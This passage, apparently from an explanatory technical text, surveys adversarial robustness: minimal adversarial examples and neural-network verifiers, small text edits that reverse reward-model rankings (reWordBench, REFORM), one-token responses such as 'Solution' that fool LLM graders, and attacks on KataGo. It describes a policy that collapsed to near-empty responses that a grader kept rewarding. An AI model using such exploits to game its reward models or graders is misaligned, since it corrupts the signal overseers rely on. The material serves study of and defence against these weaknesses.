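The proof also has to stop the inputs from taking values between 0 and 1. The formula printed for this purpose wrongly allows 0.5, but requiring $x-\max(0,2x-1)=0$ for every input fixes the error. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a verifier may still be fast on many networks that people train in practice.

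### How close an attack came to the minimum

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues combined an attack with Reluplex to compute the smallest change almost exactly. They started with an adversarial example from the Carlini-Wagner attack, one of the strongest at the time, which gave an upper bound. Then they used Reluplex to check for an adversarial example within half that distance. If it found one, the upper bound fell, and if it proved that none existed, the lower bound rose. They repeated this until the two bounds were less than 0.001 apart. Starting from an upper bound of 0.042, this takes at most six queries.

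The network had to be tiny, so it had three layers of 24 hidden units and about 20,000 weights. It recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images, with 97% accuracy. For each of ten images, Carlini and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make the network classify it as each of the nine wrong digits. They ran these 90 searches on an ordinary network and on one with adversarial training, and measured distance by $L_\infty$ and $L_1$. Linear constraints can describe limits on both of these distances, but not an $L_2$ limit, which is curved.

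| Network and norm | Searches finished | Attack, average distance | True minimum, average | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $L_\infty$ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, $L_\infty$ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, $L_1$ | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, $L_1$ | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column averages the gaps from each search, so it doesn't match the ratio of the two averages. Six finished searches are too few to support the 34.9% figure. In the other three rows, the attack came within about 12% of the minimum on average, which is very good for a method that offers no guarantee.

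In many individual cases the attack did worse, and the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the change it found. For one image of a 9, it missed the minimum by 21% to 47%, depending on which wrong digit it targeted. The gradient had first led the search away from the closest adversarial example, and the search then settled on a more distant one. Starting from random nearby points didn't help much. Taking a small step towards the true minimum first did help, but an attacker would have to know where that minimum was.

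The experiment also tested whether adversarial training protects a network against attacks other than the one it trained on, which running an attack cannot establish. If the network had learned to resist only that attack, the attack's distance would rise but the true minimum would not. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks, with and without adversarial training, the attack's average distance rose from 0.042 to 0.18 and the average true minimum rose from 0.039 to 0.165. The minimum therefore grew by a factor of 4.2, nearly as much as the attack's distance, and this increase holds against every possible attack within the same norm.

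However, in 7 of the 35 cases the minimum got smaller, by 12.8% on average. A developer who looked only at the overall average would miss these. The 35 cases may also not be typical, because they are the ones Reluplex could finish in time. Carlini and colleagues expect that a defence which fails on large networks will usually fail on small ones too, so testing a small network can expose a bad defence with less computation, though it can't show that a good result carries over to a large network.

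### What verifiers can handle

The 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* described this exact method as too slow for large networks, although faster ones had already appeared. Researchers now compare verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 sets.

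The main image classifiers in the 2026 competition have between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, more than a hundred times as many as Carlini and colleagues' network. The organisers reused these networks from the 2022 competition, so the standard tests have hardly grown in size since then. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proof or by finding a counterexample. It solved at least 191 of the 400 problems on these classifiers, even if all 209 of its failures were among them, with a time limit of 100 seconds per problem. The competition also includes a network with 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 problems allow changes to only one pixel, which are far easier to rule out than changes to the whole image.

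Verification is hard for reasons besides network size. The competition's vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as language models, have fewer than 80,000 parameters because their designers shrank them to make verification possible. In another test, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems on six networks trained for provable robustness. It left 5% of the problems undecided overall and 14% on the hardest network. Solving one of these problems also shows only whether a network withstands changes of a fixed size, so finding the smallest change that fools it means solving several for each picture.

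A lower bound is reliable only if the software that proves it is correct. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, compared with one for the winner. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, came second with none. One set of problems tests for such mistakes by using networks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find, so a verifier that declares one of these networks safe must be wrong. Roth and colleagues similarly planted exploits in games.

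Developers therefore can't compute exact minima for the systems that the 2018 proposal was about. The reward models that Bukharin and colleagues retrained have 8 billion parameters, over 2,000 times as many as the competition's main image classifiers. For a network of that size, developers have only upper bounds on the smallest change, and the evidence that attacks come close to the minimum is from a network with 72 hidden units.

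### The case against small changes

Much of the work on small perturbations presented them as a security threat. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system that an attacker could fool only with a change nobody would notice, but found no convincing example. People who stream a boxing match illegally crop the picture or film a television screen, since their viewers don't mind. Spammers create images from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which is easier than designing a subtle sticker and works in any light.

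They also point out that an attacker can submit unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. One of the 2026 competition's networks classifies images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A verifier proved it robust on 66% of test images, but its ordinary accuracy was 84%, so it misclassifies about one unaltered image in six. Many defences against small changes increase the number of such mistakes.

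The norms are also poor measures of what people notice. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) treats two pictures a small $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ distance apart as visually identical, which is right for very small distances. But two pictures can look almost identical and still be far apart. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet it is a large change under every norm because the pixels along each sharp edge change completely.

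Robustness to one kind of change may therefore be a poor guide to robustness to another. Gilmer and colleagues tested a digit classifier trained to withstand $L_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3, using the method that Carlini and colleagues had found effective. It failed every time they altered only the background. A single straight line drawn at random across the image also fooled it, after a median of six tries, although anyone could still read the digit.

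*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no limit on how much attackers could change a picture. Defenders would submit a classifier that labels a picture as a bird, labels it as a bicycle, or abstains. Attackers could inspect the classifier and submit any picture. They would win if the human judges all agreed that it showed a bird, or all agreed that it showed a bicycle, and the classifier confidently gave the other label. To prevent defenders from submitting a classifier that always abstains, the contest would require it to label at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures correctly. The first classifier to go unbeaten for 90 days would win the main prize.

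Christiano is one of the paper's authors, and the contest resembles his earlier game. Both have a judge, a requirement that the input be fair, and a stopping rule based on failed attacks. The contest covers threats that a distance limit leaves out, but people have to judge every picture, so the organisers planned to accept at most ten a day from each team.

### What a minimal case is good for

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with parts of the paper's argument and gave his own view in it. He wrote that, for security, the share of inputs that cause errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them, and use them against several models. Some small perturbations meet all three conditions. He also thought they were useful for basic research when they reveal a shortcoming in how networks work. He agreed that a developer should weigh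 ordinary errors against errors under attack by how often attackers appear. In one comparison reproduced in the paper, a defended network was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Minimal perturbations also help developers diagnose mistakes, even if no attacker exists. An ordinary misclassified photograph differs from correctly classified ones in thousands of ways, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the mistake. A minimal perturbation gives the developer two inputs, one classified correctly and one misclassified, that differ as little as possible. That difference must have caused the failure, and the developer can run both inputs again after each repair to test it.

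The norm determines how much the difference reveals. In the two-input example, the $L_1$ minimum changes only the second input, which has more influence on the score. The $L_2$ minimum changes both inputs in proportion to their weights. The $L_\infty$ minimum changes both by the same amount, so it shows only the direction in which each input pushes the score. $L_0$ or $L_1$ is therefore better for a developer who wants to know which feature caused a failure, although $L_\infty$ is one of the most common choices in image research. An attack that fails to find the minimum can also point to the wrong feature, because it may have crossed the boundary at a different point.

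### Smallest, likeliest and most harmful

The smallest perturbation that causes a failure needn't be the one most likely to occur. Suppose that the two inputs in the example are sensor readings with independent, normally distributed errors, and that the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The likeliest error that reaches the boundary then minimises

$$\frac{\delta_1^2}{2\cdot 2^2}+\frac{\delta_2^2}{2\cdot0.5^2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad 3\delta_1+4\delta_2=-10$$

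The solution is $(-3,-0.25)$. It is 1.5 times as long as the $L_2$ minimum of $(-1.2,-1.6)$, but its probability density is 57 times as high because most of its error is in the noisier sensor. The two perturbations would be the same only if both sensors were equally noisy. Neither gives the total chance of failure, which is about 6% and depends on all the errors beyond the boundary.

The smallest change that causes a mistake doesn't necessarily cause the most harmful one. Carlini and colleagues searched separately for the smallest change that produced each wrong digit, so they obtained up to nine minima per picture instead of one. For a traffic sign, the smallest change might make a classifier read "stop" as "give way", while a change twice as large makes it read the sign as a speed limit, which is far more dangerous. A search for any wrong label would report only the "give way" mistake.

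The 2018 proposal deals with this by counting only unacceptable outcomes. It still treats them all as equally bad, so a developer who thinks some are much worse than others has to run a separate search for each.

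## Small edits to text that change a reward model's verdict

An attacker can make small changes to the text a reward model judges until its verdict changes, as attackers do with images and image classifiers. This combines the two searches in the 2018 proposal, because the attacker targets a reward model and looks for the smallest change that works.

A single score means little by itself, so the verdict here is which of two responses scores higher. Let $y_w$ be the better response to a prompt $x$ and $y_l$ the worse one, and suppose the reward model ranks them correctly. The attacker edits the better response into $y'$ and solves

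$$\min_{y'}\; d(y_w,y')\quad\text{subject to}\quad r_\phi(x,y')<r_\phi(x,y_l)\;\text{ and }\;r^*(x,y')>r^*(x,y_l)$$

The attacker can edit either the better or the worse of two responses. The edit must make the reward model score the worse response higher without changing which response is actually better.

### Why text is harder than images

Words can't be changed gradually the way a pixel's brightness can, so gradients give only rough guidance about which edits to try. The number of possible edits also grows very quickly with the number of words changed. For a response of 100 words and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 5 million ways to replace one word and about 12 trillion ways to replace two. At 1,000 scores a second, testing every one-word substitution takes 83 minutes, while testing every two-word substitution takes almost 400 years. If no one-word substitution changes the verdict,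 the developer has proved that at least two words must change, but can't get much further by exhaustive search.

The condition on the true reward $r^*$ is even harder. Researchers working with images assume that a small change doesn't alter the correct label. This assumption fails for text, because deleting the word "not" can turn good advice into dangerous advice. Every edit to text therefore needs some check on whether it changed the quality.

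### Three measures of an edit

Edit distance counts the words that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. For similarity of meaning, researchers use an encoder, a neural network that converts each text into a list of numbers. If the lists are $u$ and $v$, the cosine distance between them is

$$1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A third option is the probability that a language model gives to the edited text. Take the sentence "Do not take this medicine with alcohol" and three edited versions:

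| Edited version | Edit distance | Meaning | Likelihood | Should the score change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do take this medicine with alcohol | 1 | Reversed | Fairly high | Yes, a lot |
| Do not taek this medicine with alcohol | 1 | Same | Very low | Slightly |
| Avoid alcohol while you take this medicine | 6 | Same | High | No |

A limit on edit distance cannot separate the first version from the second, and a limit that excludes the first also excludes the harmless paraphrase. Distance in meaning is closer to what the developer wants, but the encoder used to measure it can also make mistakes. It may place a sentence near its negation because the two share a topic and almost all their words. Likelihood measures how natural the edited text is rather than how much it changed, so it works more like the plausibility condition in Christiano's game.

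### Rewordings that should leave the ranking alone

Researchers can avoid judging every edit by using only edits that should not change the verdict. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) does this with 28 transformations of the questions and answers in RewardBench. Some add quotation marks or typing errors, some paraphrase the text, and others rename the variables in a program. For three of them, including one that deletes a word at random, the edited text had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their more natural transformations don't always preserve the meaning exactly.

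They compared rankings instead of scores because ten quotation marks around a response make it slightly worse, so a lower score could be fair. But if both responses in a pair get the quotation marks, the better one should still rank higher.

Ten reward models, all near the top of RewardBench, lost accuracy under most kinds of change, and some did worse than guessing. The classifier that was most accurate on the original questions lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. In the mathematics questions, the final answer is always in a box in the correct solution and under a heading in the wrong one. Swapping the two formats reduced one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so that model had partly learned to recognise the format.

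The researchers wrote these transformations without looking at any particular reward model, and they expect edits tailored to one to do more damage. Synonym swaps had little effect in the Adv-RM tests, but those attacks had to do more than reverse a close ranking.

To make a reward model more robust, Wu and colleagues trained one to give a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ similar scores. With $s$ for the score in the training data, the loss is

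$$\big(r_\phi(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

with $\alpha=10$. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

| Questions | Original text, ordinary training | Original text, with paraphrase term | Altered text, ordinary training | Altered text, with paraphrase term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Harder chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
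| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

The most encouraging result is that training on paraphrases also helped against quite different changes. But Wu and colleagues measure robustness by the drop in accuracy between the original and altered text, which overstates the benefit of this training. They report that the drop on harder chat questions shrank by about half, from 16.6 points to 8.7, but slightly more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original text. On safety questions, the drop shrank even though the new model was less accurate on both the original and altered text.

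The new reward model loses some accuracy on the original text, but *reWordBench* argues that this may not matter because that accuracy partly reflects quirks of the test, such as the answer formats. There is better evidence for the new model from a test in which each reward model chose the best of 64 responses. The new model's choices won up to 59% of comparisons, though the judge was the same language model that had written the paraphrases. Later work, such as *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), also tests its reward models on reWordBench.

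### Answers with nothing in them

Quality is also easy to check when the response is almost empty. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) studied language models that grade responses. The grader receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and outputs "yes" if the response matches the reference or "no" if it doesn't. A response that consists only of a colon can't match any reference answer, so every "yes" is an error. It also differs from an empty response by only one character.

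The researchers found the problem by accident during a reinforcement-learning run, when the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). Most were openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", yet the grader, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it accepted the single word "Solution" 90.5% of the time. If the grader judges real solutions correctly, a policy that solves fewer than 90% of the problems would get more reward by always writing "Solution".

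Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such responses, including a blank space, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often each grader accepted them, both on average across all combinations of response and question set and for the grader's worst combination.

| Grader | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
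| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained as a grader | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained as a grader with the repair | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Claude failed most often when given a blank space instead of an answer to a competition mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their failure rates don't describe current graders, but the rates show how badly a grader can fail while agreeing with people on ordinary responses.

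A likely cause is that the grader tries to answer the question instead of comparing the response with the reference. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, attributes a weakness in such judges to this tendency and describes it as stronger in larger models. The experiments fit that explanation fairly well. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average error on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-ended questions, where a grader often needs the question to judge the response. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority vote sometimes increased the error sharply, raising the smaller Qwen model's error on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%. The error rate did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters made fewer of these errors than both larger models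 and those with 1.5 and 3 billion.

To repair the model, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled them all as wrong. A typical one states only that the solver needs to find the average. They added these to 160,000 ordinary grading examples and trained on the whole set. Training on the ordinary examples alone reduced the average error from 12.6% to 1.1%, but the worst case was still 11.5%. The repair barely reduced agreement with people, which was 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance, compared with 0.91 without it.

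None of the ten test responses appeared in the added data, so the grader had learned something more general than a list of forbidden phrases. But ten fixed responses are a small sample of possible attacks, and the researchers found more by searching for phrases with similar encodings. GPT-4o accepted one of these, "mental process", 16.1% of the time on GSM8K.

### Edits in a chosen direction

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses edits that change a response's quality to explain why a reward model prefers one response to another. GPT-4o first picks out the words in the two responses that bear on one attribute, such as clarity, correctness or harmlessness. It then rewrites the preferred response to be worse on that attribute, or the rejected one to be better, keeping its changes close to those words. With 15 attributes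 and two responses, each comparison produces 30 edited versions.

An edit that reverses the reward model's preference is a *counterfactual*, and one that doesn't is a *semifactual*. In one example, about advice on school exams, making the preferred response vaguer lowers its score but leaves it ahead, while making it encourage cheating drops its score below the other response's. The developer learns that the reward model is more sensitive to cheating than to vagueness in that comparison, and can average such results over many comparisons.

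The reward model is right to change its preference when an edited response encourages cheating, so a counterfactual isn't necessarily a failure. A semifactual can also be a failure, for instance if GPT-4o introduces a serious error and the reward model still prefers that response to a correct one. The method finds edits near the point where the verdict changes, but someone still has to decide which verdicts are wrong.

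Jiang and colleagues checked that their edited responses stayed close to the originals by measuring word-level edit distance and the cosine distance between encodings. They didn't search for the smallest edit that reverses a preference.

### REFORM: letting the reward model guide the search

GPT-4o chooses its edits without access to the target's scores. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) argue in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* that flaws depend on the particular reward model, so the search should use that model's scores. Their method, REFORM, searches for good responses that score too low and bad responses that score too high.

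To find good responses with low scores, REFORM starts with a language model $\pi$ that has learned to write the kind of response people preferred. At each step it takes the five most likely next tokens and chooses the one that solves

$$\min_t\;\big[\,r_\phi(x,\,y_{<i}\,t)-\alpha\log\pi(t\mid x,y_{<i})\,\big]$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far. The first term favours tokens that lower the score, and the second favours natural text. (The paper prints a plus sign before $\alpha$, which would favour unnatural text, contrary to the stated aim.) Suppose that $\alpha=0.5$ and the response so far is "That is". Three invented candidates compare as follows:

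| Next token | Reward-model score | Probability | Value to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| illegal | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.55 |
| ILLEGAL | −0.8 | 0.05 | **0.70** |
| iLLegaL | −1.0 | 0.001 | 2.45 |

REFORM writes "ILLEGAL" and moves on to the next token. With $\alpha=0$, it would have chosen the third candidate and soon produced nonsense. The reward model was trained on complete responses, so its scores for unfinished ones are only approximate.

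To produce bad responses that the reward model scores highly, REFORM reverses every preference in the training data and trains a second language model on the result. This model writes the kind of responses people rejected, and REFORM picks the tokens that raise the reward model's score.

A new version of the better response counts as a failure if it scores below the original worse response, and a new version of the worse response counts as one if it scores above the original better response. Pathmanathan and Huang apply the method to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, citing earlier evidence that these pairs influence the reward model most. They add the failures to the training data with the correct ranking and train a new reward model from scratch.

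REFORM was tested on two sets of human preferences about helpful and harmless responses. It was better than both random rewriting and the attribute method of Jiang and colleagues at finding good responses with low scores. For bad responses with high scores, the simpler methods also worked, and REFORM missed some cases. It found more when it could choose from ten or more tokens, but the text became less readable.

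The researchers then made four kinds of change to the better responses: adding unnecessary words, capitalising harmful words, repeating them and misspelling them. The retrained reward models lost less accuracy on average than ordinary ones, though they did slightly worse on capitalisation. They also did better than RRM, which needs eight times the original number of training pairs, whereas REFORM adds 10%. The paper shows these gains only in charts.

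On unchanged test pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these drops amount to three and nine pairs and could easily be due to chance. When the researchers continued training the old reward model on the new pairs instead of training a new one from scratch, accuracy on the second dataset fell to about 52%, barely better than guessing.

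The filter is supposed to keep only real failures, but both datasets grew by exactly 10%. That is the growth expected if the filter removed nothing, since 5% of the pairs each got two new versions. Either every version was a failure, which is hard to reconcile with the missed cases, or the reported totals include versions that should have been filtered out.

### Who checks the new responses

REFORM assumes that a model trained on good responses writes good ones. The evaluation used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check this assumption, but no person checked the responses before they went into the training data. The filter can make the problem worse because it keeps responses with low scores, and a reward model that works properly gives bad responses low scores. For example, if 5% of the supposedly good responses are bad, and the filter passes 90% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones, then about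 19% of the responses that pass are bad. Retraining then teaches the reward model to prefer these bad responses.

One of the paper's examples has a doubtful label. A user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The preferred response in the data suggests glitter and scores 3.2, and the rejected one suggests dirt or cat litter and scores 0.7. REFORM generates a rambling, misspelled refusal that scores −3.6 and labels it a good response that was scored too low. Some people would prefer a refusal to the cat litter suggestion, but others would find the refusal useless. Pathmanathan and Huang say that developers could ask people to label the new responses, as the 2018 proposal intended.

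The refusal also has little in common with the suggestion to use glitter. REFORM writes each response from the prompt and doesn't limit how far it can differ from the original, so it finds failures but not small edits. A developer who wants to know what caused the low score has to reduce the difference between the two responses afterwards.

### Shrinking a failure with delta debugging

Software engineers have a standard method for narrowing down which part of an input causes a failure. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes delta debugging, an algorithm that removes parts of an input for as long as the program still fails. In the paper's case study, the Mozilla web browser crashed after 95 user actions. The algorithm reduced these to three, and it reduced 896 lines of the web page to the single line that caused the crash, using 139 automated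 tests. It needs only a test that detects whether the failure still occurs, according to Saarland University's page on the method.

Deleting words from a response usually produces bad grammar, and the reward model may then lower its score for a good reason. It is safer to start with an edited response and undo edits instead. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) describes a similar use, in which the algorithm narrows down a set of code changes to those that make a program fail.

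Suppose someone makes eight harmless edits to a good response, and the reward model then prefers a worse response. Edits 2 and 3 together are enough to reverse the verdict, and so is edit 7 alone, but the developer doesn't know this. Delta debugging starts by testing half of the edits. If neither half is enough, it tries smaller groups, then leaves out one group at a time.

| Test | Edits applied | Verdict reversed? | What follows |
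|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Yes | Drop edits 5 to 8 |
| 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and then 3, 4 | No | Try single edits |
| 4 to 7 | 1, 2, 3 and 4, each alone | No | Leave out one at a time |
| 8 | 2, 3, 4 | Yes | Drop edit 1 |
| 9 | 2, 4 | No | Keep edit 3 |
| 10 | 2, 3 | Yes | Drop edit 4 |

In the earlier tests, neither edit 2 nor edit 3 was enough alone, so the algorithm stops. Its result is *one-minimal*, which means removing any single edit restores the correct verdict. A smaller result exists, because edit 7 would have been enough by itself, but the algorithm dropped edit 7 after the first test and never tried it alone.

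Being certain of finding the smallest set could require testing every combination, which is 255 tests for eight edits and more than a billion for 30. Trying each edit alone first takes eight tests in this example and would find edit 7. The developer can also run the algorithm several times, shuffling the edits before each run, and keep the smallest result.

If all eight edits together preserve the meaning, most subsets will too, but some may change it because some edits depend on each other. For example, if two edits swap the names of a buyer and a seller and a third changes the verb to match, applying only the first two reverses who sold to whom. Someone should therefore read the final response, which is much less work than reading every version the algorithm tested.

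Delta debugging can also add parts to an input that works while removing parts from one that fails, to narrow the difference between them. In the example, the response with edits 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 still gets the correct verdict, and adding edit 2 reverses it. The developer then has two responses that differ by one edit, which makes the cause easier to study. However, both are several edits away from the original response, and edit 2 alone would not have reversed the original's verdict.

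## Go programs that stayed beatable, and how to estimate what a search has missed

Delta debugging shrinks a known failure, but it doesn't estimate how many others remain. Experiments with the Go program KataGo suggest how much a search can miss. Researchers found a way to beat KataGo, its developer retrained it to resist the attack, and new attackers then beat the retrained versions.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, usually with 19 × 19 points. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The program KataGo learned the game by playing against itself, and chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search. It plays more carefully with more *visits*, which are roughly the positions the search examines before each move. With 64 visits, it is already stronger than any human.

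Go should favour the defender, because an attacker can only place stones or pass, and KataGo plays far better than people do. The rules determine the winner, so the experiment needs no gold reward.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker by having it play against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. The attacker could run positions through KataGo's network but had no access to its weights. It used the network's outputs to predict KataGo's replies when searching ahead.

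The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

They trained another attacker against the program with this rule, and it found a different weakness: it lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually predicts a 99% chance of winning until shortly before the capture, often just one move before. This attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, where each move takes over an hour on a good home computer.

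The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it, but the researchers know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before.

Wang and colleagues also used a near-minimal change to look for the cause. They compared two positions that differ by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with a gap in the ring. The network's activations were similar for both positions up to its 25th layer and then diverged sharply in a few channels of the 26th. Retraining KataGo against the attack changed the same channels.

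### Three defences and the attackers that beat them

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original attacker had won none of 50 games against the latest version at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the retrained versions, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

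In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two defences of their own. The last column of the table gives the attacker's training compute as a percentage of the target's.

| Target | Attack | Target's visits | Attacker's wins | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
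| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and retraining | Ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and retraining | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The new "gift" attack gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from taking stones back. In February 2024 the developer added positions from this attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training, but another ring attacker still beat the May version.

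For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and retraining for nine rounds. During retraining, the target played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. At 256 visits, each retrained version soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had trained against. But the ninth attacker beat the final version in 59% of games at 4,096 visits. A new attacker that had not trained against the intermediate versions won 81% at 512 visits, though only 4% at 4,096. The defence also seems to have weakened the program's ordinary play, since the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the final version when both had 4,096 visits.

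The third defence replaced the convolutional network, which processes the board by combining small local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers thought the reliance on local patterns might be why KataGo misjudged large rings. The new program also lost to a ring attack. Training the attacker took more than four times as much compute as training the target, but only because the target's training was short. Even the original attacker, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

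People can easily stop all these ring attacks by capturing the attacker's stones inside the ring before the attacker closes in. To an amateur, the attacks are variations on one idea. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, likewise said that the new attacker's method and the one used against the vision transformer were still attacks on a ring. But the retrained networks could withstand one variation and lose to the next. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent with the same blind spots.

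Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report the most encouraging later result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. Their network, which alternates convolutional and transformer layers, reduced the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, not against an attacker trained against the new network. KataGo had also done well against the old attacker until somebody trained that attacker further.

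Retraining made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more retraining could make KataGo impractical to exploit. But when an attack stops working, the developer learns only that this particular attacker can no longer find weaknesses, as happened with Adv-RM's attacker after two rounds.

An attacker trained with different settings may do better even if it uses the same method. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tests six defences for trained agents against 432 attackers that differed only in their training settings. The strongest 5% of attackers, about 22 for each defence, overlapped little from one defence to another. A developer who reuses the settings that broke the last version may therefore be testing the new one with a weak attacker.

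### What 3,000 clean trials prove

As with the driving and walking agents, a tester needs about $3/p$ random trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs with probability $p$. The same arithmetic in reverse is the *rule of three*. If $n$ independent random trials produce no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. One failure in those trials would raise it to about 1 in 630.

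The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the conditions in which the system will operate, and that the system stays the same throughout. Attackers violate the first two assumptions. An attacker bases each attempt on the results of earlier ones, so 3,000 attempts may include only a few tactics. If it tries ten tactics 300 times each, and each tactic either always works or never does, it has in effect made ten trials. The bound is then $1-0.05^{1/10}$, or about 26%, and it applies to the tactics this attacker might try, not to what users do. If the developer retrains the system along the way, earlier trials are weak evidence about the current version.

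The Go results show how the rule can mislead. The original attacker's 50 losses give an upper bound of 6% on how often it would have beaten that version of KataGo at 32 visits. That is a fair estimate for that attacker, but after more training, it won 47% of its games even though KataGo was searching more.

Importance sampling can correct for a biased choice of inputs if the tester knows how likely each input is in ordinary use. A simulator can supply these probabilities for racetracks, but nobody knows how likely a language model's users are to write a particular prompt.

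### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

When an attacker does find failures, the developer can check how often they repeat. If the last fifty all resemble earlier ones, the search has probably found most of what it can find. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, puts a number on this. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once among $n$ failures, then

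$$\Pr[\text{the next failure is of a new kind}]\approx\frac{f_1}{n}$$

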